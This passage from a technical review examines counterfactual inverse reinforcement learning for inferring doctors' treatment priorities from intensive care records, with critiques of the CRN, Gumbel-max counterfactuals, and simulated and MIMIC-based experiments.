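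The CRN's main test used a simulator of lung tumours, in which patients could have chemotherapy, radiotherapy, both or neither. Patients whose tumours had recently been larger were more likely to be treated, and a setting called the confounding strength controlled how much more likely. At a strength of 1, the chance of each treatment ranged from 38% for the smallest tumours to 62% for the largest. At 10, it ranged from under 1% to over 99%. The simulator could produce the outcome of every option, so Bica, Jordon and colleagues could check predictions for treatments that were not given, which is impossible with hospital records. At strength 10, balancing reduced the error in predictions one step ahead by 48.1% compared with the same network without balancing. The CRN also beat networks that used inverse probability weights by about 17% at strengths above 6. With a strength of 5 and a horizon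 of three steps, it picked the better of chemotherapy and radiotherapy for 83% of patients, compared with 75% for the weighted networks.

These results are good, but balancing can remove information needed to predict outcomes. In the 200-patient example, severity is the only thing that predicts treatment, so a perfectly balanced representation can't contain severity. An outcome predictor that uses this representation can learn only the raw averages of 34% and 26%, which is the error that balancing should remove. In practice, the outcome term restores some of the information about severity, and the result depends on λ. *Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (2024) calls this problem representation-induced confounding. It adds that the theoretical guarantees for balancing cover only single decisions and require a representation that loses no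 information about the patient.

### Later tests of balancing

*Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but still balanced the representation by training it not to predict treatment. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of the CRN and the Causal Transformer with and without balancing. It used the tumour simulator and a second dataset that combined real MIMIC-III patients with simulated treatments and outcomes. Some of its results for the CRN follow. Lower errors are better, and the two datasets' errors are on different scales.

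| Data | Steps ahead | Error with balancing | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, strength 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Tumour, strength 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Tumour, strength 3 | 5 | 1.69 | 0.96 |
| Tumour, strength 10 | 1 | 4.96 | 4.71 |
| Tumour, strength 10 | 5 | 7.33 | 7.73 |
| Intensive care | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Intensive care | 6 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which suggests that balancing had little effect on predictions one step ahead. The original study, by contrast, found a 48% improvement at strength 10 on the same simulator. The two studies trained and tuned their networks separately, which may explain some of the gap.

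Huang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to what CIRL needs, a model that still works when the policy changes. They trained models at strength 10 and tested them at strength 1, on patients whose treatment depended much less on tumour size. One step ahead, the CRN's error was 1.57 with balancing and 1.34 without it, a difference about three times the reported standard deviation. If balancing protected a model against a change of policy, it should have lowered the error in this test.

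To find the cause, they also tried to reconstruct the patients' original measurements from the Causal Transformer's representations at strength 10. This worked only when the representations had not been balanced, and results for the CRN were similar. Balancing had therefore removed information about the patient, as one would expect from the severity example. Simple methods sometimes did best. When predicting two steps ahead at strength 10, a linear model with inverse probability weights had an error of 2.04, against 6.53 for the CRN.

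Other work also casts doubt on balancing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Treatment Selection for Clinical Time Series* (2024), putting more weight on a balancing term had a negligible effect on the reliability of what-if predictions. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) argues that balancing generally harms estimates. Balancing can help if patients for whom doctors rarely vary their choice of treatment also respond similarly to one another. There is no particular reason to expect this in medicine, since doctors may agree on how to treat each of several very different kinds of patient.

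Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, argue that the CRN and the Causal Transformer estimate the wrong quantity for treatment plans of several steps, so some error would remain even with unlimited data. They point out that balancing was introduced to reduce random error in small samples, not to correct for confounding. Valentyn Melnychuk, who was first author on the Causal Transformer paper, is a co-author. Their alternative trains a network to carry out G-computation directly, by repeated regressions from the last step back to the first. *DeepBlip* (2025) also calls the CRN's handling of confounding heuristic. The CRN is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026).

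The objection about treatment plans mostly doesn't apply to CIRL, because CIRL uses predictions only one visit ahead. The loss of patient information is still a concern, since it affects predictions at any horizon. An analyst can check how much this loss matters by fitting the outcome model with and without balancing and comparing the resulting reward weights.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong weight

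Even a modest error in the outcome model can change the apparent priorities a great deal. Take the cancer patient from the beginning, for whom treatment would lower the expected tumour from 0.6 to 0.4 and raise side effects from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose doctors treat about half of such patients, dislike side effects, and look only one visit ahead. An even split suggests that they find the two options about equally good, so a reduction of 0.2 in the tumour must be worth an increase of 0.3 in side effects. The weights are then −0.6 and −0.4. If the outcome model gets the effect on the tumour wrong, the same decisions lead to different weights:

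| Predicted effect of treatment on the tumour | Weight on tumour | Weight on side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 0.2 (correct) | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Shrinks by 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Grows by 0.05 | +0.86 | −0.14 |

Halving the predicted benefit doubles the ratio of the weights, from 1.5 to 3. In the last row, the model wrongly predicts that a helpful drug is harmful, as in the severity example, so the doctors appear to want larger tumours.

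Small errors add up over many visits. Suppose the model overstates the tumour by 0.02 after every treatment and is correct after waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will overstate the tumour total by about 0.36 for a policy that treats at all 20 visits, and by nothing for a policy that never treats. The error in the doctors' own total will be somewhere in between, so the errors won't cancel when CIRL compares the totals.

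The predictions also become part of the simulated histories, so errors in them can change later decisions. If a candidate policy treats tumours above 0.6, a prediction of 0.61 when the correct value is 0.59 triggers another round of treatment. The policy's totals will then include side effects that it would not have caused in a real patient.

Ordinary validation can easily miss these errors. An analyst can hold back some patients and compare the model's predictions with what happened to them, but those patients received only the treatments their doctors chose. A model can do well on this test and still be wrong about the alternatives, which is why studies of outcome models depend so heavily on simulators.

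### When doctors nearly always agree

The overlap condition is easy to meet in theory, but whether the data are adequate depends on how many patients received the rarer treatment.

Suppose there are 1,000 severe patients with the same risks as before, and doctors treat 990 of them. The estimate of the untreated risk then relies on ten patients and has a standard error of about 16 points, so it could easily be 35% when the true risk is 50%. Treatment, with a risk of 40%, would then look harmful. If doctors instead treat 800 patients and leave 200 untreated, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 10-point benefit is fairly easy to detect.

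The tension between overlap and consistent decisions is most harmful here. If the model wrongly predicts that patients do better untreated, the fact that clinicians treated nearly everyone becomes strong evidence for the wrong weights. The model could make this error because the ten untreated patients may well have been unusual in ways that nobody recorded.

Longer treatment plans make the shortage worse. If doctors have an 80% chance of agreeing with a plan at each visit, about a third of patients will follow it for five visits, but only about 1% for twenty. If the chance is 20%, about 3 patients in 10,000 will follow it for five visits, and each gets a weight of 3,125. Analysts often cap such weights. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) object in *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* that capping introduces a bias of unknown size, because choosing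 the right cap would require the missing outcomes.

Their own method gives more weight in training to patients who had a reasonable chance of following either of the two plans being compared. It gave more stable estimates than earlier methods when overlap was poor, because it concentrates on the patients about whom the data are informative. That would suit a study of decisions on which doctors differ. It would help less with CIRL's candidate policies, because weighting can't replace data on choices that no doctor made.

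### Two meanings of "what if"

So far, a what-if outcome has meant an expectation, such as a 50% risk without treatment given a severe patient's history. A different question is what would have happened without treatment to a particular patient who was treated and did well. The answer need not be 50%, because the good result is itself a clue about the patient. The literature often uses "counterfactual" for both questions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, separate them clearly, calling the expectation forward-looking and the question about a particular patient retrospective.

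Data alone can't answer the retrospective question. Of every 100 severe patients, 60 would do well with treatment and 50 would do well without it. A perfect clinical trial would reveal both numbers, but it would not show how many patients belong to both groups, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. There are two extremes:

- If treatment never harms anyone, all 50 patients who would do well without it are among the 60 who do well with it. Ten of the 60 owe their good outcome to the treatment, so our patient would have had a 17% chance of a bad outcome without it.
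- If the groups overlap as little as possible, 10 patients do well either way, 50 do well only with treatment and 40 do well only without it. Our patient's chance of a bad outcome without treatment would then have been 50 in 60, or 83%.

CIRL needs only the expected outcome. This is the right choice for explaining decisions because an explanation should use what the doctor could have known, and the doctor had to choose before anyone knew how the patient would respond. Using the expected outcome also avoids an assumption that no experiment could test.

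The retrospective question matters when someone reviews a past case. In a malpractice claim, for example, the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error.

### Replaying one patient's treatment

To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag assume a specific mechanism, the *Gumbel-max model*. It applies when the patient's condition falls into one of a limited number of states. Each possible next state gets a score, and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs:

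score of a state = log(probability of that state under the treatment) + random noise

The noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so each state is selected with exactly its assigned probability. To predict what would have happened under another treatment, one draws noise values that would have produced the state that actually followed, keeps them, substitutes the probabilities under the other treatment, and checks which state is now selected. The noise represents whatever was particular to this patient at this moment. For our severe patient, the model gives a 17% chance of a bad outcome without treatment, the lowest value compatible with the data.

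The model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. Changing the treatment can replace the observed state with another only if the change multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. So if a different drug would have made recovery more likely and every other state less likely, a patient who recovered would also have recovered on that drug. This condition is sensible, but no data can confirm it.

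They tried the model on simulated sepsis patients with four vital signs, three possible treatments and, in a fifth of cases, diabetes. They generated 1,000 courses of treatment from a good policy, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and fitted a model and a new treatment policy to the rest. The new policy was worse than the original, but standard evaluation methods rated it higher. Replaying individual patients overestimated the new policy just as much on average, but it identified specific cases to check. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died and the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. A clinician with the full chart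 could have spotted the mistake.

*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents an algorithm that uses the same mechanism to search for improvements to one patient's course of treatment. It finds the changes to at most k decisions that would have led to the best result on average. It works backwards from the last decision, keeping track of how many changes remain. Unlike CIRL, the algorithm takes the goal as given.

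The data came from 73 of the 77 therapy patients in a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, each with 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The patient's state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from 11. The best alternative improved the result only slightly for most patients, and by more than 3% for 20% of patients. Allowing more changes added little on average, though for one patient three changes improved the expected result by 9.5%. The algorithm suggested replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient had begun to get worse. A psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, since restructuring thoughts is very hard for a severely depressed patient.

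Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret the small gains as a sign that most therapists' choices were close to optimal. That may be right, but the analysis could hardly have detected choices that were far from optimal. The 73 patients had at most 1,460 sessions, an average of about 27 for each of the 55 combinations of five severity levels and 11 themes. The researchers also started by assuming that severity usually stays the same or changes by one level, whatever the theme, and they excluded any combination that no therapist had tried. They acknowledge that the suggestions depend heavily on the Gumbel-max model and that they had not shown the suggestions to the therapists concerned.

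Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the single mechanism and calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible mechanism allows. Without further assumptions, their formulas give the range of 17% to 83% for a bad outcome in our severe patient. They then add counterfactual stability and a condition of their own, that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay. A good outcome had a 50% chance without treatment, so after we see the patient do well, its chance in the replay must be at least 50%. This narrows the range for a bad outcome to 17% to 50%.

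In their simulated sepsis case, the average gap between the lowest and highest probabilities was only 0.14, with or without the extra assumptions. In a more random grid world, it was 0.55 with the assumptions and 0.65 without. They also used the ranges to find treatment policies that do as well as possible under the least favourable mechanism. For sepsis, these policies had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies from the Gumbel-max model. But for one simulated patient with a disastrous course of treatment, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, and neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

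The ranges cover only uncertainty about the mechanism. Lally and colleagues assume that the probability of each next state under each treatment is known and that there are no hidden confounders. If an analyst estimated the 40% and 50% risks from confounded records, both ends of the range would be wrong.

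## First tests: a simulated tumour and antibiotics in intensive care

A real doctor's reward weights are unknown, so Bica and colleagues first tested CIRL on simulated doctors whose weights they had set. They then ran it on intensive care records and compared the resulting weights with medical guidelines.

### Six simulated doctors

Each simulated patient has a tumour of volume x and a level of side effects z, and at every visit the doctor either treats or waits. Both quantities depend on the previous five visits:

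x = (mean of the last 5 values of x) − 2.5 × (treatments in the last 5 visits) + 2.5 + noise

z = (mean of the last 5 values of z) + 0.5 × (treatments in the last 5 visits) − 5 + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average patient starts with a tumour of 30 and side effects of 2. A course of treatment ends when the tumour disappears or reaches 50, when side effects reach 15, or after 20 visits.

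The doctor's reward is the weighted sum from the tumour example, with both quantities rescaled from 0 to 1. Bica and colleagues tried three pairs of weights, with the tumour's weight first: (−0.3, −0.7), (−0.7, −0.3) and (−0.5, −0.5). They created six doctors by combining each pair with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5. A recurrent network learned each doctor's policy by Q-learning inside the simulator. Each doctor then treated 10,000 patients, and CIRL received only the discount factor and those patients' records.

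The doctors treat with a probability that rises smoothly as treatment becomes more attractive, so they sometimes take the worse action. A constant κ sets how sharply the probability rises. When κ is high, treatment depends closely on the patient's condition, so the outcome model has more confounding to correct and fewer similar patients who were treated differently to compare. Bica and colleagues don't report the value they used.

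The simulations probably used slightly different equations from the ones printed. The paper describes side effects as rising under treatment, but under the printed equations, a patient with side effects of 2 who has had treatment at all five visits would go to 2 + 2.5 − 5 = −0.5. If the simulator stops side effects from falling below zero, treatment has almost no downside and all six doctors should treat everyone.

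If it lets them go negative, the problem is nearly as simple. One extra treatment lowers the rescaled tumour by 0.05 at the next visit and raises rescaled side effects by 0.033. Its later effects keep the same ratio whatever the patient's history. Leaving aside courses that end early, a doctor should treat everyone if the weight on the tumour is more than two-thirds the size of the weight on side effects, and nobody otherwise. Doctors with weights of (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.7, −0.3) would have the same best policy, and no method could distinguish them using that policy alone. History would not matter either, yet methods that ignored it did much worse in the experiment. Repeating the test would require the original code.

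### The rival methods

Bica and colleagues compared CIRL with four other methods. "MB" stands for model-based, and "DSFN" stands for Lee and colleagues' deep successor feature network.

| Method | What it sees | How it evaluates a candidate policy |
|---|---|---|
| MB(x)-IRL | Current measurements | One-visit predictions from an ordinary network |
| MB(h)-IRL | Full history | One-visit predictions from an ordinary recurrent network |
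| DSFN | Current measurements | Successor features learned from recorded steps |
| DSFN(h) | Full history | Successor features learned from recorded steps |
| CIRL | Full history | One-visit predictions from the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN) |

The gap between MB(x)-IRL and MB(h)-IRL measures how much the patient's history helps. Comparing CIRL with DSFN(h) tests whether predicted outcomes work better than recorded steps for evaluating policies that doctors never followed.

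MB(h)-IRL is the most informative method to compare with CIRL because it uses the same kind of reward and the same learning algorithms, but its outcome model does not correct for the doctors' treatment habits. Bica and colleagues therefore attribute CIRL's advantage over it to that correction. However, the two outcome models also differ in their layers and in the settings that the researchers tuned. Using the CRN with its balancing term switched off would have been a cleaner comparison. It would have been worth doing because Huang and colleagues later found that balancing made little difference to the CRN's predictions one step ahead.

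Bica and colleagues trained every outcome model on 9,000 of the 10,000 patients and used the other 1,000 to choose its settings. For the CRN, they chose the version that best predicted the outcomes of the treatments patients had received. With a simulator, they could also have checked predictions for treatments patients did not receive, but they report no such check, so it is unclear how much of CIRL's remaining error came from its outcome model.

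### Recovering the weights

Bica and colleagues tested CIRL most directly by checking whether it recovered the weights they had put in. They did this for one of the six doctors, with weights of (−0.3, −0.7) and a discount factor of 0.99, and trained each method ten times. CIRL's estimates came closest to the true weights. MB(h)-IRL also gave side effects more weight than the tumour, but its estimates varied much more from run to run. MB(x)-IRL failed to recover the weights. They could not include the DSFN because its reward applies to the hidden layers of a network.

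This is good evidence that the method can work, and it supports using patient histories. But the task was small. With two outcomes and the correct signs, the method has to find only one ratio, compared with seven for the eight outcomes in the antibiotics study. Bica and colleagues also don't report the same test for the other five doctors, although they had already generated the records. Testing the doctor with equal weights would have been useful because it would have shown whether the method tends to exaggerate differences.

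### Matching the doctors' decisions

Bica and colleagues ran the policies learned for all six doctors on 1,000 new simulated patients. They measured action-matching accuracy and the total reward each policy earned under the doctor's true weights. The published results for CIRL and the best competing method are as follows.

| Discount | Weights | Best rival | Accuracy: CIRL | Accuracy: rival | Reward: CIRL | Reward: rival | Reward: doctor |
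|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.3, −0.7 | MB(h)-IRL | 81.8% | 77.8% | −2.89 | −3.23 | −2.72 |
| 0.99 | −0.7, −0.3 | MB(h)-IRL | 75.5% | 70.2% | −3.92 | −4.10 | −3.61 |
| 0.99 | −0.5, −0.5 | DSFN(h) | 83.7% | 80.6% | −3.41 | −3.60 | −2.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.3, −0.7 | DSFN(h) | 89.5% | 80.4% | −2.79 | −3.95 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | −0.7, −0.3 | DSFN(h) | 73.2% | 71.0% | −2.91 | −3.05 | −2.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | MB(h)-IRL | 80.4% | 75.6% | −4.27 | −4.35 | −3.97 |

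CIRL came first for every doctor on both measures, leading in accuracy by 2.2 to 9.1 percentage points. The standard errors are all below one point, but they only reflect the choice of test patients. Retraining the models might change the results by more than that, as the scatter in the other methods' weights suggests, so the smallest leads are not very secure.

Some of CIRL's original lead came from its access to patient histories. An earlier version of the paper, *Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Counterfactuals for Understanding Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020), did not include DSFN(h). For the doctor with equal weights and a discount factor of 0.99, CIRL was then 10.3 points ahead of the nearest rival. Giving histories to the DSFN raised its accuracy from 73.4% to 80.6% and cut the lead to 3.1 points. For the other five doctors, histories changed the DSFN's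 accuracy by less than one point.

An accuracy of 81.8% is hard to judge because the doctors choose partly at random, while each of CIRL's candidate policies always makes the same choice for the same history. If a doctor takes the preferred action 85% of the time, no fixed rule can be expected to match more than 85% of the decisions. This limit depends on κ, so CIRL might be close to the best possible result for some doctors and far from it for others.

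The shortfall in reward is more informative. CIRL's policies incurred 5% to 23% more in penalties than the doctors did. Random choices by the doctors can't explain this at a discount factor of 0.99, because always taking the better action would do at least as well as sometimes taking the worse one. The likely causes are errors in the weights, the outcome model or the Q-learning, but the results don't show which.

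The rewards in the table also seem to be undiscounted sums. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, a total with a discount factor of 0.5 can't fall below −2, but all the totals in the lower half of the table are below −2. The policies for those three doctors were therefore scored on a quantity that neither the doctors nor CIRL had tried to maximise.

With weights of (−0.7, −0.3), the doctor who looked far ahead scored −3.61, worse than the −2.36 scored by the doctor who mostly considered the next visit or two. The score is a long-run total, so the far-sighted doctor should have done better, and that doctor's policy was well short of the best one for its own reward. CIRL allows for experts who fall short in this way, but a policy close to the far-sighted doctor's is not necessarily a good treatment policy, even by that doctor's own priorities.

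### Conditions that favoured the method

The simulated doctors fitted CIRL's assumptions unusually well. Their reward was a linear function of exactly the two outcomes that CIRL used. Their decisions depended only on tumour volume, side effects and past treatments, all of which were in the records, so there were no hidden confounders. CIRL was also given the right discount factor, which no hospital could supply.

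In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) tested CIRL with linear and nonlinear rewards. They ran it on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, with 5,000 courses of treatment from an optimal policy. They used the simulator's exact probabilities as the outcome model, so prediction errors could not explain a poor result. With a linear true reward and a discount factor of 0.9, CIRL's policy scored 1.63 and the expert's scored 1.71. When the reward followed a curve for each vital sign, CIRL's policy scored −7.64 and the expert's scored −0.88.

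In the linear case, an older max-margin method that used features of the patient's current state instead of predicted outcomes also scored 1.63. When the effects of treatments were known exactly, the what-if reward gave no advantage in that setting, though CIRL did slightly better than the older method at a discount factor of 0.5. This suggests that much of CIRL's lead in its own tests came from better predictions, not from the form of its reward.

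Neither team tested CIRL with a hidden confounder. They could easily have done so in a simulator by deleting a variable from the records before running the method, as Oberst and Sontag did with glucose.

### Antibiotics in intensive care

For the test on real data, Bica and colleagues used the MIMIC-III records of 6,631 patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care. The action was whether to give antibiotics, and they set the discount factor to 0.99. The earlier version of the paper lists eight outcomes: temperature, white blood cell count, glucose, platelets, haemoglobin, blood pressure, blood oxygen and breathing rate.

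CIRL gave the largest weight to temperature and the next largest to white cell count, which is consistent with clinical practice. Bica and colleagues point out that fever and a high white cell count are signs of the body-wide inflammation that accompanies sepsis. Doctors often treat patients with these signs before they are sure of an infection, because missing a serious infection is usually worse than giving antibiotics unnecessarily. They have a reason to stop when both measurements return to normal.

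There are no true weights to compare them with, so this agreement is the only check on the explanation, and a fairly lenient one. At least four of the eight outcomes (temperature, white cell count, blood pressure and breathing rate) are familiar signs of sepsis. A random ranking would put two of these four in the top two places about 21% of the time, and clinicians could probably have made sense of any such pair.

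The choice of outcomes also matters, because CIRL can only divide the weight among the outcomes it is given. *POETREE* (2022), a later study of antibiotic decisions in MIMIC-III, says that it follows Bica and colleagues in using eight measurements, but its list has heart rate, haematocrit, creatinine and potassium in place of glucose, platelets, blood oxygen and breathing rate. Heart rate tends to rise with fever, so if an analyst leaves out heart rate, temperature may get some of its weight.

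The ranking also depends on the range of each measurement in the data. One patient with leukaemia could double the range of white cell counts, and therefore the weight on white cell count. White cell count might then rank above temperature even though the doctors' priorities had not changed.

### Size without direction

Bica and colleagues show the size of each weight but not its sign. They describe the largest as a weight on reducing temperature, which implies that it was negative. For the other outcomes, readers can't tell from the figure whether the doctors appeared to want higher or lower blood pressure, or more or less oxygen in the blood.

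This is a realistic worry. Chang and colleagues fitted their own linear what-if reward to decisions about low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. It matched clinicians' actions about as well as a curved reward did, but it favoured lower systolic blood pressure, which the treatment is meant to raise. A chart showing only the sizes of the weights would have hidden this mistake and might have made blood pressure look like a sensible priority.

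Even with the correct sign, a linear reward can't express doctors' preference for a normal temperature, and some patients with sepsis have an abnormally low one.

### A goal or a warning sign

It's also doubtful that doctors give antibiotics to lower a patient's temperature, since paracetamol would often be enough for that. They give antibiotics to clear an infection, and they use temperature to judge whether there is one and whether the drugs are working. Bica and colleagues write that the model identifies "the factors that are driving the decision-making", a phrase that describes a warning sign at least as well as a goal.

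The outcomes in the reward are the same measurements that doctors use for diagnosis, so it is hard to separate what doctors want from what they react to. Adding survival or a cleared infection to the outcomes would help. If the weight on temperature then fell sharply, temperature was probably a proxy for one of the added outcomes.

The way Bica and colleagues selected patients may also have distorted the predicted outcomes. Their data include only patients who received antibiotics at some point. Suppose doctors initially withhold antibiotics from 100 patients with a fever, 60 of them improve by the next day, and 50 of those 60 never need antibiotics. Those 50 are missing from the data. Only 10 of the remaining 50 improved, so the chance of improving without treatment looks like 20% when it was 60%. An outcome model fitted to such records would overstate the benefit of antibiotics, and the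 CRN can't correct for patients who aren't in the data. The error would differ in size between outcomes, so it could change the ratios of the weights.

Hidden confounders are also likely. A doctor who suspects an infection will look at blood cultures, chest scans and the state of a surgical wound, none of which are among the eight measurements.

### The 83.4% accuracy

On patients held out from training, CIRL matched 83.4% of the decisions about antibiotics. MB(h)-IRL matched 77.5%, DSFN(h) 75.3%, DSFN 73.5% and MB(x)-IRL 70.1%. As in the simulation, the methods did better with full histories.

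Bica and colleagues don't report how often their patients were on antibiotics. If the patients received them at 80% of the recorded decisions, a rule that always predicted antibiotics would score about 80% without using any patient data. *POETREE* suggests that the decision is hard to predict. In its data on 4,222 patients, it measured how often a model gives a higher probability of treatment to a randomly chosen treated case than to a randomly chosen untreated one. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure. A simple decision tree without access to history also scored 0.50, and the best of four models scored 0.68. These results don't conflict with those of Bica and colleagues, because the patients and the measure differ, but a good part of the 83.4% may reflect how common one of the two choices was.

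Even high accuracy in predicting actions would be weak evidence that the weights are right. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a grid of nine squares, where another method's predicted actions fitted the data although its estimate of the reward stayed close to zero.

### One hospital, one set of weights

All the patients came from the same Boston hospital, so the study could not test whether CIRL can compare institutions, although the paper gives this as one of its main purposes. A comparison would also require knowing how much the weights vary by chance. Bica and colleagues could have estimated this by randomly splitting the patients into two halves and running CIRL on each. Because the same hospital treated both halves, any difference between the two sets of weights would be an error of the method. A difference between two hospitals would have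 to be clearly larger than this error before it could be attributed to the hospitals.

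## Low blood pressure in intensive care: straight-line and curved rewards

Most vital signs have a safe middle range, with danger on both sides. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Association Between Mean Arterial Pressure on 28-Day Mortality Risk*, studied 34,981 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston intensive care database. The risk of death within 28 days was lowest when mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, was between 70 and 82 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Each extra mm Hg was associated with 7% lower odds of death below 70 mm Hg and about 1% higher odds above 82 mm Hg.

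When a single straight line was fitted to the same patients, the odds of death fell by just under 1% for each extra mm Hg across the whole range. From 82 to 120 mm Hg, the straight line predicts that the odds fall by about a quarter, while the two-sided model predicts that they rise by nearly half.

Temperature and heart rate follow a similar pattern. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Association of body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients*, found the lowest hospital mortality at about 37 °C in two large databases. *Body temperature as a dynamic host-response biomarker in sepsis* puts the lowest risk in sepsis nearer 37.6 °C, and *Maximum heart rate and mortality in sepsis patients* reports the fewest deaths at a maximum of about 70 to 110 beats per minute. These findings don't prove that moving a patient into the range saves lives, since the illness that lowers a patient's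 blood pressure may also cause their death. But doctors do aim for ranges, which CIRL's linear reward can't express. Low blood pressure, or hypotension, is a good test of how much this limitation matters, because the usual treatments (intravenous fluids and vasopressors) can raise the pressure too far.

### Clinicians' goals as a decision tree

For *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) first interviewed intensive care doctors. The doctors tended to think in categories, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure, so the researchers based the reward on categories too. With clinicians' advice, they chose five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen). The method divides each measurement into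 low, medium and high, learns where the boundaries lie, and assigns a reward to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They stopped at five because the number of combinations triples with each added measurement, and 29 measurements would give about 69 trillion.

They learned the rewards by *adversarial IRL*, which trains two models against each other. The *generator* is a treatment policy. The *discriminator* learns to tell whether a single step of treatment came from the records or the generator, and its scores supply the reward. The generator then retrains to increase its reward, which makes its steps more like the clinicians', and the discriminator retrains on the differences that remain. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess.

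The original version of this method tries out the generator in a live environment, whereas Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used records of similar patients. To predict what follows a treatment, their method finds recorded patients in nearly the same state who received it, and copies what happened next to one of them. This keeps the predictions realistic, but it matches patients only on their latest measurements, not their histories. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also gave the generator a warm start from an imitation policy, as Lee and colleagues had done.

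The data came from 16,502 patients in MIMIC-III, divided into half-hour steps, with five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors. The imitation policy alone matched 73.69% of held-out decisions. IRL matched 71.08% with an unrestricted neural network as the reward and 64.43% with the tree-shaped reward, so making the reward readable lowered the match rate by nearly seven points. Most mismatches were by a single dose level. The worst mismatches were at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that doctors were relying on factors outside the five measurements.

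In return, a doctor could inspect the reward. The researchers had penalised complexity, which left only about 73 of the 243 combinations with a reward clearly different from zero. When they summarised the unrestricted network's reward with a decision tree of the same size, the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the network's reward had no comparably simple description.

The tree-shaped reward was lowest for low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate, and an intensivist confirmed that these fitted the goals of treatment. He had expected the boundary for low blood pressure to be higher than 47 mm Hg, but suggested that a doctor might act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. If so, the reward function should contain 47, the outcome the doctor is trying to avoid, rather than 55, when treatment starts.

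The intermediate rewards were less convincing. In places the model penalised abnormal creatinine more than low blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors do little to change creatinine. The order of the intermediate rewards also varied between training runs, while the highest and lowest rewards stayed much the same. These problems may arise partly because the records mix decisions by many doctors with different habits. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) later used IRL on intensive care data to identify decisions that depart from the consensus.

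### One curve for each measurement

Chang and colleagues kept the adversarial method but changed the reward in two ways. It depends on the measurements that follow a treatment, as in CIRL, and it takes the form of a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one curve per measurement:

R = f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(temperature) + …

If every curve is a straight line, the reward is linear, like CIRL's. A clinician can check the curves one at a time, and each new measurement adds only one curve, so Chang and colleagues could include 29. The drawback is that measurements can't interact. A blood pressure of 60 lowers the reward by the same amount whether lactate is normal or dangerously high, whereas the decision tree could treat those cases differently.

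Their discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the clinicians as

eᶠ / (eᶠ + π)

Here π is the probability that the generator would choose the treatment. The exponent f is the reward plus a correction for how much the patient's general prospects have changed, so the reward doesn't have to include credit for progress towards a better state. Suppose eᶠ is 0.3 for giving a vasopressor, and the generator gives one to 10% of such patients. The discriminator then calculates the probability that a vasopressor step came from a clinician as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Retraining on this reward makes the generator choose vasopressors more often. Once it does so 30% of the time, the probability drops to 50%, and the discriminator can't distinguish the generator's vasopressor steps from a clinician's.

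The generator can't treat real patients, so a recurrent network predicts the measurements that would follow the generator's choices. Chang and colleagues trained this outcome model with inverse probability weights. As in CIRL, they predicted only one step ahead from recorded histories, and when training the generator they gave simulated steps half the weight of real ones.

They also added a *behaviour-cloning penalty* to address the cold-start problem described earlier. It keeps the generator close to an imitation of the clinicians early in training, then shrinks steadily and reaches zero halfway through.

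### A simulation with a curved true reward

Chang and colleagues first tested their method in the sepsis simulation where CIRL did badly with a curved true reward. That reward gave a normal heart rate 0, a low one −0.8 and a high one −1, with similar penalties for the other vital signs. The table gives the total each policy earned under the true reward, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Method | Reward depends on | Curved true reward | Linear true reward |
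|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | What-if outcomes | −7.64 | 1.63 |
| Adversarial, straight lines | What-if outcomes | −6.45 | 1.70 |
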